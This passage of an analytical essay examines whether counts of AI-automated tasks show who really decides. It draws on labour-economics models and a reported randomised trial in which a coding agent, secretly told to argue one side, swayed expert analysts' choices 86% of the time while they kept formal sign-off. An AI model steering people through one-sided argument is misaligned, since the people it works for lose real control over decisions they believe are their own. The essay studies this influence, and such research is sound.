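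Even a perfect forecast of hiring would not show who has authority over decisions. If task measures are meant only to predict labour demand, nobody can cite a low task share as evidence that people remain in control. The ratings are already used well beyond their intended purpose. Lund and colleagues document that policy analyses of who will be harmed, and when, still rely on the 2023 scores.

The payroll study also gives some evidence that counting tasks is not enough even for tracking employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues included the overall amount of AI use, the automated share and the share that complements workers in the same analysis, only the automated share was associated with significantly lower employment among the young. Employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation higher on that measure. The division of work between people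 and AI therefore carried information that the total amount of use did not, although the labels "automated" and "complements" are a poor guide to who decides.

### Deciding is on the list

Defenders of task counts can also object that the loan officer example was unfair because it put everything that matters into one task, "judging the application", so a count could not show much. Deciding is work, and O\*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* includes "Making Decisions and Solving Problems", which it defines as analysing information and evaluating results to choose the best solution. It separately lists "Developing Objectives and Strategies" and "Coordinating the Work and Activities of Others". A bank could split the officer's judgement into choosing which terms to consider, estimating the risk, setting the rate and ruling on exceptions. If AI took over any of these, a count of these smaller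 tasks would show it.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts a list of this kind for the research that leading AI companies do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wanted to know how close AI is to doing that research itself. O\*NET was too coarse to help. Its nearest occupation has 15 tasks, and the first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

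The group compiled its own list of over sixty tasks from published work and brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle, each with its own inputs and outputs. The fourth, "Run", covers carrying out training runs and deploying systems. Its input might be a finished benchmark with its supporting software, and its output a set of results. It has three parts, each with several tasks: monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the user-facing service reliable.

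The group split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It tried to divide work that needs "taste" especially finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe. A decision that stayed with people long after AI had taken over the surrounding work would therefore be listed as a separate task.

Each task then receives a grade from 0 to 5, which reflects the group's own opinion of how far current AI automates it.

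| Grade | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the task |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The task, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large pieces, under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects course and approves |
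| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its grades "quite subjective" and its list a first attempt. It hopes that researchers will track the fraction of automated tasks over time, survey staff about how much AI helps with each one, and sort companies' usage logs into activities such as writing experiment code or deciding which experiment to run next. It also concedes that a list of what human researchers do would not capture what matters if AI made progress in a very different way.

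A task list alone records that somebody makes a decision, but not who settles it. The grades partly fill that gap. Between grades 3 and 4, the person stops making the decisions and starts approving what AI has done, which is close to the transfer of decisions at issue. Ordinary exposure ratings include no comparable step.

But grade 4 covers both of the bank branches described earlier. As far as a grader can tell from the outside, the officer who reads each file before approving it and the officer who only clicks are both supervising and approving. The scale also ties control to the amount of work. A research lead might ask AI which of ten experiments to run, always adopt its first choice, and then spend a week designing that experiment by hand. AI has then done perhaps 2% of the labour but made the most important decision. A grader would give this a 2 based on the labour, but might give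 it a 4 based on the choice.

Averaging the grades loses more information. Suppose 6 of 60 tasks are decisions about what to do, graded 2, and the other 54 are graded 3. If all six decisions move to 4, the average rises only from 2.9 to 3.1. This is easy to fix, because anyone with the grades can report the six decisions separately, and Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own research, which makes such comparisons possible. Fixing the problem with approvals requires information that the grades don't contain.

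O\*NET may soon run into the same difficulty. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) proposes 16 indices of AI's impact for the database, most of them in pairs of one for automation and one for augmentation. It defines automation as AI that acts "without human approval", chooses the next step and carries it out. Augmentation is AI that assists people while "keeping humans fully responsible for decisions". An officer who approves every recommendation unread still gives human approval, so her work cannot count as automation. It would most naturally fall under augmentation, because she is formally responsible for the decisions. The definitions do not separate approval without judgement, which is the case in dispute, from approval with it.

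Like exposure ratings, the indices would also describe what current technology could do, not what the officer's own bank has let it do.

### An old practice that owners can reverse

Another defence accepts that AI may settle many questions but holds that this is nothing new. Shareholders already leave pricing to managers, who leave it to analysts. Firms have hierarchies partly because nobody at the top can know enough to decide everything. In a well-known model published by the economist Luis Garicano in 2000, workers handle common problems and refer difficult ones to people who know more. On this view, giving a decision to AI would be one more assignment of work to whoever does it best, and a bank would give nothing up as long as it could quickly reassign the work.

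*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* shows how far this way of thinking can go. Its firm has several layers of managers above a layer of ordinary workers, and a person or an AI system can fill a position at any level. The firm gives a task to AI when

C(AI) + λR(AI) < C(human) + λR(human).

C is the cost of having the task done, R is the risk involved, and λ is the firm's aversion to risk. AI's cost includes a share of its training cost, and that share falls as the firm deploys the system more widely. Its risk combines unreliability, breaches of regulation and damage to reputation.

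Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer costs 40 and has a risk of 5. If λ, the weight on risk, is 2, her total is 50. A system that costs 20 and has a risk of 25 totals 70, so the officer keeps the task. Wider deployment cuts the system's cost to 11 and its total to 61, which is still higher than hers. If better compliance then cuts its risk to 18, its total falls to 47 and it takes over the whole task, because the basic model assigns each task entirely to the candidate with the lowest total. People and AI share a task only if their totals tie or another rule applies, such as a minimum human share.

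Suppose a regulator requires that people do at least 10% of the task. The model then assigns 10% to people and 90% to the AI system. The firm's costs are the same whether the officer spends her share of the work weighing doubtful cases or clicking "approve". The paper states that the model does not determine whether the AI holds formal authority or whether a manager keeps final responsibility. Its results therefore cannot show that delegation to AI leaves authority with the people who held it before.

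One of its theorems even counts against the idea that delegation is harmless if it can be revoked. The theorem assumes that AI's total cost, including risk, never rises, that people's total cost stays fixed, and that switching between them costs almost nothing. Under these assumptions, once giving the whole task to AI is the cheapest choice, no other choice ever becomes cheaper. The bank can still take the decision back, but it never has a financial reason to.

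The owner has little reason to complain while those assumptions hold, but they are generous. A bank that no longer trains people to judge loans will find such people scarcer and more expensive, and switching back will cost money. If the AI then turns out to be riskier than anyone thought, the bank will need its right to revoke when that right is worth least.

The defence also covers only the owner. Even if the bank has lost nothing, the officer has lost discretion, and applicants now depend on a different decision-maker.

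Delegation is still worth measuring even though it has a long history. Economists have studied it in firms for decades. In 2014, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured workers' autonomy and how many people each manager supervised, and found that information technology and communication technology had distinct effects on both. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* cites this finding as a warning against assuming that every technology affects delegation in the same way.

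### What statisticians can count

The most practical defence of task counts is that real authority is extremely hard to observe. No payroll file or household survey records what an officer would have decided without AI. Task lists are public, so researchers can rate the tasks again next year, link them to employment records and compare occupations or countries. Of the 19 core studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed, 16 used O\*NET data in some way. A rough measure that many people share may be more useful than a better one that exists for only one bank.

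This is probably the strongest of the four arguments, but task measures are less comparable than they look. Lund and colleagues report a test that applied the 2023 exposure scale unchanged, with three newer AI models as raters. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between the raters. Their ratings differed most for supervisory roles and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Supervisors mostly decide and coordinate, so the ratings are least stable where a transfer of authority would matter a great deal.

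Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. A Danish study had to leave out occupations for which American and international classifications did not match cleanly, and a British one had to assume that some job categories were equivalent. Even within the United States the list keeps changing, as O\*NET's managers have added, dropped and re-rated tasks over twelve quarterly updates since 2023. The counts still have some use, but they depend so heavily on the rater that they lose much of the advantage claimed for them as a shared measure.

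Some aspects of authority already appear in official data. O\*NET includes "Freedom to Make Decisions" in its descriptions of working conditions, which are separate from its task lists. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Work Context* defines the same item as the extent to which a job lets the worker make decisions without supervision. It has separate items for "Automation", the degree to which the job is automated, and for how often the worker makes decisions that affect other people, money or the employer's image. Canada's government evidently considers discretion distinct from automation and thinks statisticians can rate it across a whole economy.

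But these items measure only the discretion a worker has in relation to a human supervisor. An officer who stopped reading the files after the bank bought its system could truthfully give the same answers as before, because no supervisor has taken any decision away from her.

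## The case that the fault lies in splitting jobs into separate tasks

Both sides of the argument over whether "deciding" belongs on a task list treat a job as the sum of its listed tasks. A third group of researchers instead sees a job as a bundle of tasks that are worth more, or cost less, when the same person does them. AI can change which tasks belong together, who passes work to whom, and how much skill the remaining work takes. A sum over tasks can't show these changes because it is the same whichever tasks AI takes and however they depend on one another.

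*The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) defines bundled tasks as those that a job requires together and that nobody can trade outside the relationship between a particular worker and firm. The value of a bundled task depends on who does it. If tasks were not bundled and workers could freely shift their time between them, each task would have the same market price everywhere, and it would be reasonable to add tasks up.

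### Why one person does several tasks

One reason jobs can be hard to split into separate tasks is that a task may require information only the worker has. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give the example of travel expenses. Professionals aren't hired to file expense claims, but most file their own because only the traveller knows why they spent the money.

Handing work from one person to another also costs money. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) weighs this against the cost of combining tasks into one job, where the firm pays for the worker's most demanding skill even while they do something simpler. Suppose a loan officer earns $50 an hour and spends 16 hours a week collecting documents, which a clerk could do for $20 an hour. Combining the tasks adds $480 a week in wages. If passing files between a clerk and the officer would cost $600 a week in explanations and mistakes,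 the bank saves money by keeping the tasks in one job.

A third reason is incentives. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding one task affects the effort a worker puts into the others. A bank can easily count the loans an officer processes, but it can't easily measure how carefully she judged them. A large bonus per loan would lead her to spend less effort on judging them. The bank can pay her a flat salary instead, or move the countable work into a separate job with its own bonus. So which tasks belong together depends partly on what the employer can measure.

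Suppose AI cuts document collection from 16 hours to 4. Idle skill then costs the bank only $120 a week, so the bank has even less reason to hire a clerk. But if AI also writes notes that bring the cost of passing files down to $100, the bank saves money by splitting the job. In both cases, AI has taken over the same 12 hours, or 30%, of the officer's week. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* finds the same two opposing pressures and concludes that jobs could become broader or narrower, depending on how much skill and time AI removes and how much coordination remains.

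The order of tasks matters too. Suppose AI can do four of the ten steps in a process. If the four are consecutive, a person can check the result once, at the end. If they alternate with steps only a person can do, somebody has to hand work to the AI and check it four times. The task count is four out of ten in both cases. Lund and colleagues conclude that scores which treat tasks as independent will systematically give wrong estimates of which jobs are at risk, and suggest adding data from job postings and workflow studies on how tasks depend on one another.

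In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Joshua Gans (2026) describes how some context is lost when one person takes over another's work. AI that only reduces this loss can lead firms to regroup tasks into different jobs "without automating anything". A count of automated tasks would then stay at zero even though the jobs had changed.

### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, where AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone. In a weak bundle, where the tasks are easy to separate, AI takes over one task and the job becomes narrower. The usual effects of replacing labour follow once demand for the product is inelastic enough, meaning that lower prices bring few extra sales. In a strong bundle, AI improves the person's work but does not replace them. Bundling therefore protects both the job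 and the worker's share of revenue, even if AI is just as good at the task in both cases.

The journalist Peter Coy reports Garicano's examples in *May Your Job Be Messy*. A junior lawyer's work on a routine contract clause is a single, clean task that AI can take over completely. A nurse or a store manager combines thinking with social and physical work, so AI mostly remains an assistant.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas uses Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model to explain why some tasks stay bundled in one job. In the model, the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the rest. If a job has five tasks and a person does each one correctly 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 77% of the time. If AI takes over one task and gets it right only half the time, average task quality falls from 95% to 86%, but the job's success rate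 falls to 41%.

These assumptions can matter more than the task data. Anthropic estimated from its November 2025 usage data that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. With the same time savings on each task, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points when Anthropic assumed that workers could not easily make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones, and rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 points when it assumed that they could.

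The strength of a bundle can change, which weakens this account. If AI makes it easier to hand over work, strong bundles may become weak, so a job that looks protected this year could later be split into separate tasks.

### Routine cases and exceptions

Bundling also occurs between people. In Garicano's model of 2000, mentioned earlier, specialists see only the cases that workers refer, because routine ones would waste their knowledge. The number of workers each specialist can support is

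n = 1 / (h × r),

where r is the share of cases that workers refer and h is the time a specialist needs per referral, as a fraction of the time in which a worker gets one new case.

Suppose a bank has 120 junior officers who each receive 100 applications a month, settle 90 and refer 10 to specialists. A specialist can answer 120 referrals a month, so each one supports 12 juniors and the bank needs ten specialists. If AI then answers nine out of ten referrals, one specialist is enough for all 120 juniors. The bank has replaced nine of its 130 staff, or about 7%, but AI now answers 90% of the difficult questions.

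If AI took over the routine cases instead, the task share would be far higher, but people would still settle everything difficult.

The effect on the juniors is less clear. In Garicano's model, people learn more when knowledge is easy to acquire and less when help is easy to get, and AI makes both easier. It can teach a junior officer to settle 95 cases out of 100 by herself, or it can make asking so easy that she learns to settle only 70. Either way, she would refer fewer cases to her superiors, so the bank's records might make her look more independent even if she had come to depend more on the system.

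### Losing the judgments or the paperwork

Two insurers each employ claims assessors who settle 20 claims in a 40-hour week. The assessors spend 16 hours inspecting damage, 12 judging claims and 12 on paperwork. One insurer has AI do the judging and the other has it do the paperwork.

| | AI takes the judgments | AI takes the paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working time AI takes | 30% | 30% |
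| Work left per 20 claims | 16 hours inspecting, 12 on paperwork | 16 hours inspecting, 12 judging |
| Claims the assessor decides in a full 40-hour week | 0 | about 29 |

The first insurer can now hire people who have never learned to judge a claim. The second needs assessors who are good at judging claims, because judging now takes up 43% of their time instead of 30%.

Autor and Thompson tested whether such differences affect pay and employment. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using a language model's numerical representation of meaning to match tasks whose wording had changed. They then identified which tasks each of 303 US occupations had lost, kept or gained. File clerks, for instance, had stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computers.

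The expertise in each task was measured by how specialised the words in its description were. "Elasticity", for example, is uncommon in everyday language and usually signals economics. A job's expertise is the average over its tasks, so it rises if the job loses its simpler tasks and falls if it loses its harder ones.

Automating the hard part of a job and automating the easy part have opposite effects on wages and employment, because expertise limits who can do the job. In the model, a worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines don't do. If machines take over the most expert tasks, more people qualify, so wages fall and employment grows. If machines take over the simpler tasks, the remaining workers spend more time on work that few people can do, so their wages rise and fewer people hold the job.

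Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly the easier part of their job and kept the harder problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost mostly the harder part and kept counting and stocking. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

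The pattern held more widely. When expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, wages grew about 1.8% more per decade and employment grew about 5% less. The number of tasks mattered separately. In occupations whose task lists grew by 10%, wages grew about 3% more and employment about 14% more. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, likewise find large and uneven effects on earnings when AI changes what a job consists of.

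Autor and Thompson built their measure from task lists, and the simple number of tasks still had predictive power, so these results don't show that task lists are useless. The mistake is to treat all tasks as interchangeable when adding them up. Expertise also explained only about 4% of the variation in wage growth left after accounting for the number of tasks and broad occupation type.

The measure works worst for managers. Their task descriptions use plain phrases such as "prepare plans", which score as inexpert, and among managers a higher score goes with slightly lower pay. The measure would therefore be a poor way to detect whether a job had lost its most important decisions.

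Newer evidence supports only half of the pattern. According to Lund and colleagues, Klein Teeselink and Carey studied hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries and found that only automation that lowers expertise predicts stagnant wages and job losses. The wage result fits Autor and Thompson's model, but the model predicts that employment in such jobs will grow. The difference may arise because the model assumes customers will buy much more when a service becomes cheaper. The small number of countries also limits the newer study's statistical power.

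### Which part of the job AI takes

Data on the use of Claude suggest that AI often does the more complex part of a job. Anthropic estimated how many years of schooling each O\*NET task requires. The average was 13.2 years across the economy and 14.4 years for tasks that appeared in Claude conversations in November 2025. If people stopped doing the tasks that Claude covers, their remaining work would require less education on average.

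For technical writers, for example, the tasks that Claude covers include "Analyze developments in specific field to determine need for revisions", which Anthropic rates at 18.7 years of schooling. The remaining tasks include drawing sketches (13.6 years) and observing production (13.5 years). The writer would lose the decision about what needs revising but keep the illustrations. Real estate managers, by contrast, would lose record-keeping and rent comparisons but keep negotiations and board meetings, so their remaining work would be more demanding.

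Anthropic calculated what would be left of jobs if the covered tasks disappeared, but it did not observe jobs changing this way. A technical writer who asks Claude which sections are out of date may still decide which ones to revise. Schooling is also an imperfect measure of expertise, since wiring a circuit breaker takes expert skill but little formal education. The gap may also have narrowed since then. Anthropic's next report (2026) found that people were using Claude for a wider range of work and that the average conversation on Claude.ai involved a slightly lower-paid task than before.

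### Different bundles under one job title

Using one figure for a whole occupation also means assuming that everyone with the same job title has the same mix of tasks. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Andrew Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job advertisements. It then used eight models to estimate how much of each task current AI could do.

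About 65% of the variation in exposure was between tasks within the same role, while profession and grade together explained only 4%. O\*NET has one list of 13 tasks for all economists, which gives an average exposure of 0.53 under this method, compared with 0.39 for the 2,818 advertisements for government economists. The advertisements show how much a single list for each occupation leaves out, although they aren't a record of what people do all day and may omit the dull administrative work that AI could do most easily.

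Jobs with similar average exposure to AI can also differ in how that exposure is spread across their tasks. Among the most exposed roles, Ledingham and colleagues separated those whose tasks were all about equally exposed from those with a mixture. Average exposure was 0.48 in the first group and 0.47 in the second, but exposure varied three times as much between tasks in the second. A manager could reorganise a mixed role around the tasks AI can't do, but a uniform role has few such tasks.

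However, the evidence on Civil Service hiring favours the simple average over measures of how exposure varies between tasks. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure was associated with about 10% fewer advertised posts. More variation between tasks was associated with 3.5% more posts, but that estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

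Ledingham and colleagues also asked a language model to redesign 10,000 roles, none of which the Civil Service has changed. In the proposals, administration fell from 30% of working time to under 25%, while assurance work such as checking and quality control rose from about 9% to nearly 15%. Two thirds of the replacement tasks explicitly involved reviewing AI output. Average exposure barely moved, from 0.456 to 0.447, even though people would spend more time checking and less time producing.

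When the model redesigned 80 teams and had to remove one post from each, headcount fell by 6.4% but the number of distinct roles fell by 17.7%, because the model merged overlapping jobs. It never cut a senior post. The most common reasons it gave for a cut were that the role lacked accountability or decision-making authority, or that its duties overlapped with colleagues' duties. Real managers might choose differently, but the exercise shows that a small cut in labour can come with a much larger change in how a team divides its work.

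### Less discretion with the same tasks

A firm can also redesign a job without changing its tasks at all. Matthias Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a firm that wants careful work but can only observe the result. Careful work always succeeds. Merely satisfactory work succeeds with probability q. The firm pays a wage w for success and nothing for failure, so the worker takes care only if

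w − c(careful) ≥ qw − c(satisfactory),

where c is what each level of effort costs the worker. The wage must therefore be at least

w = [c(careful) − c(satisfactory)] / (1 − q).

Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes both kinds of work easier but helps most with satisfactory work. A chatbot can produce an acceptable report in seconds, but checking whether it is right still takes effort. Workers are therefore more tempted to settle for the acceptable version, and the firm has to pay more to prevent it.

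In this invented example, success is worth 10 to the firm, satisfactory work succeeds 60% of the time, and the worker's best alternative is worth 0.8.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's cost of careful work | 4 | 3.5 |
| Worker's cost of satisfactory work | 2 | 0.5 |
| Lowest wage that secures careful work | 5 | 7.5 |
| Firm's profit if it pays for careful work | 5 | 2.5 |
| Firm's profit if it accepts satisfactory work | 3.2 | 4.7 |

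Before AI, the firm pays for careful work, but with AI it does better to accept satisfactory work at a flat wage of 1.3. Fahn and colleagues call the first arrangement a "good job" because the worker has discretion and responsibility for quality. They call the second a "bad job", in which the worker follows a narrow, standardised procedure.

The firm and the worker both lose in this example. Profit falls from 5 to 4.7, and the worker's wage minus the cost of effort falls from 1 to 0.8. The firm might prefer to do without AI, but it can't easily stop employees from using chatbots secretly. Better alternatives for workers would help, because the firm would keep the good job if the worker's best alternative were worth more than 3.

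The model has not been tested on data, and its result depends on the firm being unable to see how carefully people work. If the firm in the example could detect half of the careless work that happens to turn out well, a wage of 4.3 would be enough and the good job would survive. AI might provide such checks, although close monitoring could itself reduce discretion.

Both this view and the authority view hold that two workplaces with the same task share can differ greatly in who controls the work, but they differ on where the control goes. The bank officer who approves every recommendation unread is allowed as much discretion as before, but the AI has gained real authority over the loans. In Fahn and colleagues' model, AI makes no decisions. The worker loses discretion to whoever writes the standard procedure, so even a perfect measure of AI's share of decisions would be zero.

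## Does the person who signs off still decide?

A loan officer's signature shows that she had the right to decide, but not what she would have signed if the AI had recommended the opposite. If officers would usually have reached the same decision without the AI, then little decision-making has moved to the AI for a task count to miss.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent, a system that carries out long pieces of work with little supervision, writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Most research on AI advice can't test this assumption because it counts how often people accept bad advice or reject good advice on questions with a right answer, and many expert choices have more than one reasonable answer.

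### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty practitioners of causal inference (the part of statistics concerned with what an action causes) analysed data with Claude Code and made a policy recommendation. In the trial's scenario, the board of a fictional farming cooperative had to decide whether to roll out its voluntary advisory service to every farm or discontinue it.

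The most detailed figures come from a sensational Chinese press report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). According to the report, about 40% of members had joined the service, and the board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity, so each analyst had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who took the option their agent favoured.

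| Choice | The two options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | All farms equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By their change over time, or by their levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined the service, or the full membership | 81% |

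Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, a large amount relative to the board's threshold of 3% to 4%. Suppose the service raises output by 8% on a small farm and by 1% on a farm nine times as large. The service passes with an average gain of 4.5% if both farms count equally and fails with a gain of 1.7% if they are weighted by production, although both calculations are correct.

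A virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to raise that option when the analysis reached the relevant point and to make the best honest case for it. It could not invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. Another coin flip set its lean on the final recommendation. The analysts were not told, and none of them guessed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

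On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent's lean 86% of the time.

### Influence and agreement

In ordinary work, an 86% agreement rate would prove very little about who decides. If 70% of analysts already prefer yield per hectare and the agent always recommends it, they will agree with the agent 70% of the time even if they ignore everything it writes. Similarly, the expert car owner approves every repair because the mechanic is always right, so a perfect approval rate doesn't show that the mechanic is making the decisions.

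The coin flip removes it. If analysts ignore the agent, 70% of them choose yield per hectare whether the agent favours it or the alternative. The gap between the two groups is then zero, and agreement with the agent averages 50%. Any gap beyond chance must come from the agent's lean, because nothing else differs systematically between the groups.

Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore measured the effect as

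P(option A when the agent favours A) − P(option A when the agent favours B).

If people follow the agent at the same rate f whichever option it favors, this equals f − (1 − f), or 2f − 1. With f at 0.86, the effect is 72 percentage points, which matches the trial's result (p < 0.001). 新智元 reports a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83 points. Applied to each row of the table, the formula gives about 84 points for what to measure and 62 for which farms to cover.

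On one reading of the result, the analyst picks whichever option the coin selects in 72 of 100 such choices. In the other 28, the analyst would pick the same option regardless, and the coin selects that option half the time, which adds 14 matches and brings the total to 86. This reading assumes that nobody picks an option just because the agent opposes it. If some people do, the agent determined more than 72 of the choices.

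That 72% is about as direct a measurement of real authority as anyone has made for AI. The analysts held all the formal authority and could have overruled the agent at any point by typing a sentence. (The 0.72 in the earlier bank example was invented, and the match is a coincidence.)

新智元 reports 38 cases in which an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. When the agent then disagreed, 60% of these analysts switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect of disagreement at 53 points (p < 0.001). One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. When Claude Code wrote the analysis and then argued for a different option on two of the choices, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

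### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on whether analysts recommended rolling out the service. When it leaned towards a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it leaned against. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with p = 0.069, which misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. They also estimate that the agent's leaning made analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that clashed with their own estimate, but the evidence for that effect was weaker still (p = 0.110).

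This offers only limited reassurance about human sign-off. The board would act on the recommendation, but the recommendation depended mostly on whether an estimate that already existed cleared 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The 82% is a rough figure because there were so few recommendations, but the pattern makes sense, since an agent that has influenced the measure, the method, the coverage and the weights can affect the recommendation without persuading anyone of it directly.

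Requiring a person to approve the final recommendation would therefore protect the part of the decision that the agent had the least direct influence on.

### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, analysts explained why they had chosen each option over its alternative. They could not look back at the conversation, but they remembered most of their decisions accurately. Of the 50 analysts, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

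The low rate of acknowledgement may be less worrying than it sounds. Someone justifying a statistical method will normally give reasons for it, not the name of whoever suggested it, and an honest person who finds a good argument convincing will repeat it. Still, the figures show that written justifications are poor evidence of independent judgement. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

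A manager also could not have told from the analysts' confidence which of them had exercised independent judgement. Those who followed every lean averaged 71 on a scale from 0 (like a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake one's professional reputation), while those who resisted at least one averaged 73, according to 新智元.

### How far the trial reaches

Fifty people is a small sample, but even the lower end of the confidence interval is a 60-point effect. KIberblick reports that Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the most striking answer. Registering late casts little doubt on a 72-point effect, but it is a reason for extra caution about the result for the final recommendation, which was close to the threshold.

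A more serious limit is that the agent was instructed to argue for a side. An ordinary agent might mention both options or ask, but it would not be neutral. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So an uninstructed agent has stable preferences, which every firm using that model would share, but the trial doesn't show how strongly it would argue for them.

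The analysts were also experienced in the method but new to the subject, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An analyst with ten years at the cooperative would probably have firmer views about what counts as productivity. The data were synthetic, and no farmer stood to lose a service. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably weaken the effect. But a trial of 50 could easily detect only a very large difference between such groups.

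Finally, both options were always defensible, so following the agent was never a mistake, and an analyst who saw little difference between the options had no reason to go against it. This reasonably explains why the effect was so large, but it only partly excuses the analysts. The choices could move the estimate across the board's threshold, so an analyst who had thought them through would have known that they mattered.

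### The eleven who worked without AI

Another 11 analysts did the same task without an agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used one. Blind reviewers found serious errors in method or code in 6 of the 11 analyses done without AI (55%) and 3 of the 50 done with it (6%), according to 新智元.

Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials. Which way each agent leaned was random, but 新智元 reports that these 11 analysts chose to work without AI, so they were not a randomised control group. They may have been weaker programmers, or less practised with the tools that most of their colleagues now use. They may equally have been more careful, in which case the true benefit of AI is larger than it looks. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and a group of 11 leaves the size of the gap very uncertain.

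Even so, the agent probably prevented many bad analyses. If so, the cooperative received better work but less of the analyst's own judgement, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts when an adviser improves and the person in charge checks less.

The agent's skill with code may also help explain its influence on other decisions. Analysts who repeatedly see it produce working code have good reason to trust its code, but no comparable reason to trust its view on whether a cooperative should care more about small farms or total production. Within a single conversation, they could easily extend that trust to its choice of what to measure.

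### Persuasion, deference and warranted trust

A person can adopt an AI's answer through persuasion, deference or warranted trust. She is persuaded if she weighs the AI's reasons and changes her mind because of them. She defers if she adopts the answer because the AI gave it. Her trust is warranted if she relies on the AI because she has good evidence that it gets this kind of question right, and would stop if that evidence changed.

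| | What she responds to | What would change her answer | Who has real authority over the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The reasons | A better reason on the other side | She does, if she hears both sides |
| Deference | The source | A different recommendation from the AI | The AI |
| Warranted trust | The AI's record on such questions | Evidence that the record is poor | The AI, within limits she sets |

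Deference transfers real authority, even when the trust behind it is warranted. A doctor who relies on a laboratory's blood count controls when to rely on it, but she doesn't decide what the count is. Good reasons for trusting the laboratory make it sensible to hand over that answer, but she has still handed it over.

It is harder to tell who decided when an AI persuades the person who signs off. A person who hears the best case for each option and then picks one has decided, even if an AI supplied every argument. But the agent in the trial influenced the analysts by "making the case for only one option", as KIberblick quotes from the paper, and it rarely explained why a competent specialist might choose the other. On 39% of the choices, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

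Even if every analyst in the trial was sincerely persuaded, the coin flip would still have determined 72% of the choices, because similar analysts accepted good arguments for opposite options depending on which arguments they heard. Persuasion, even without dishonesty, therefore transfers real authority to the party that selects the arguments when the other party doesn't look for more.

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". A later trial could test this by having the agent state its preference without giving reasons. If the effect stayed near 72 points, deference would explain most of it, and if the effect nearly disappeared, the arguments would. They suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but their trial did not test either remedy.

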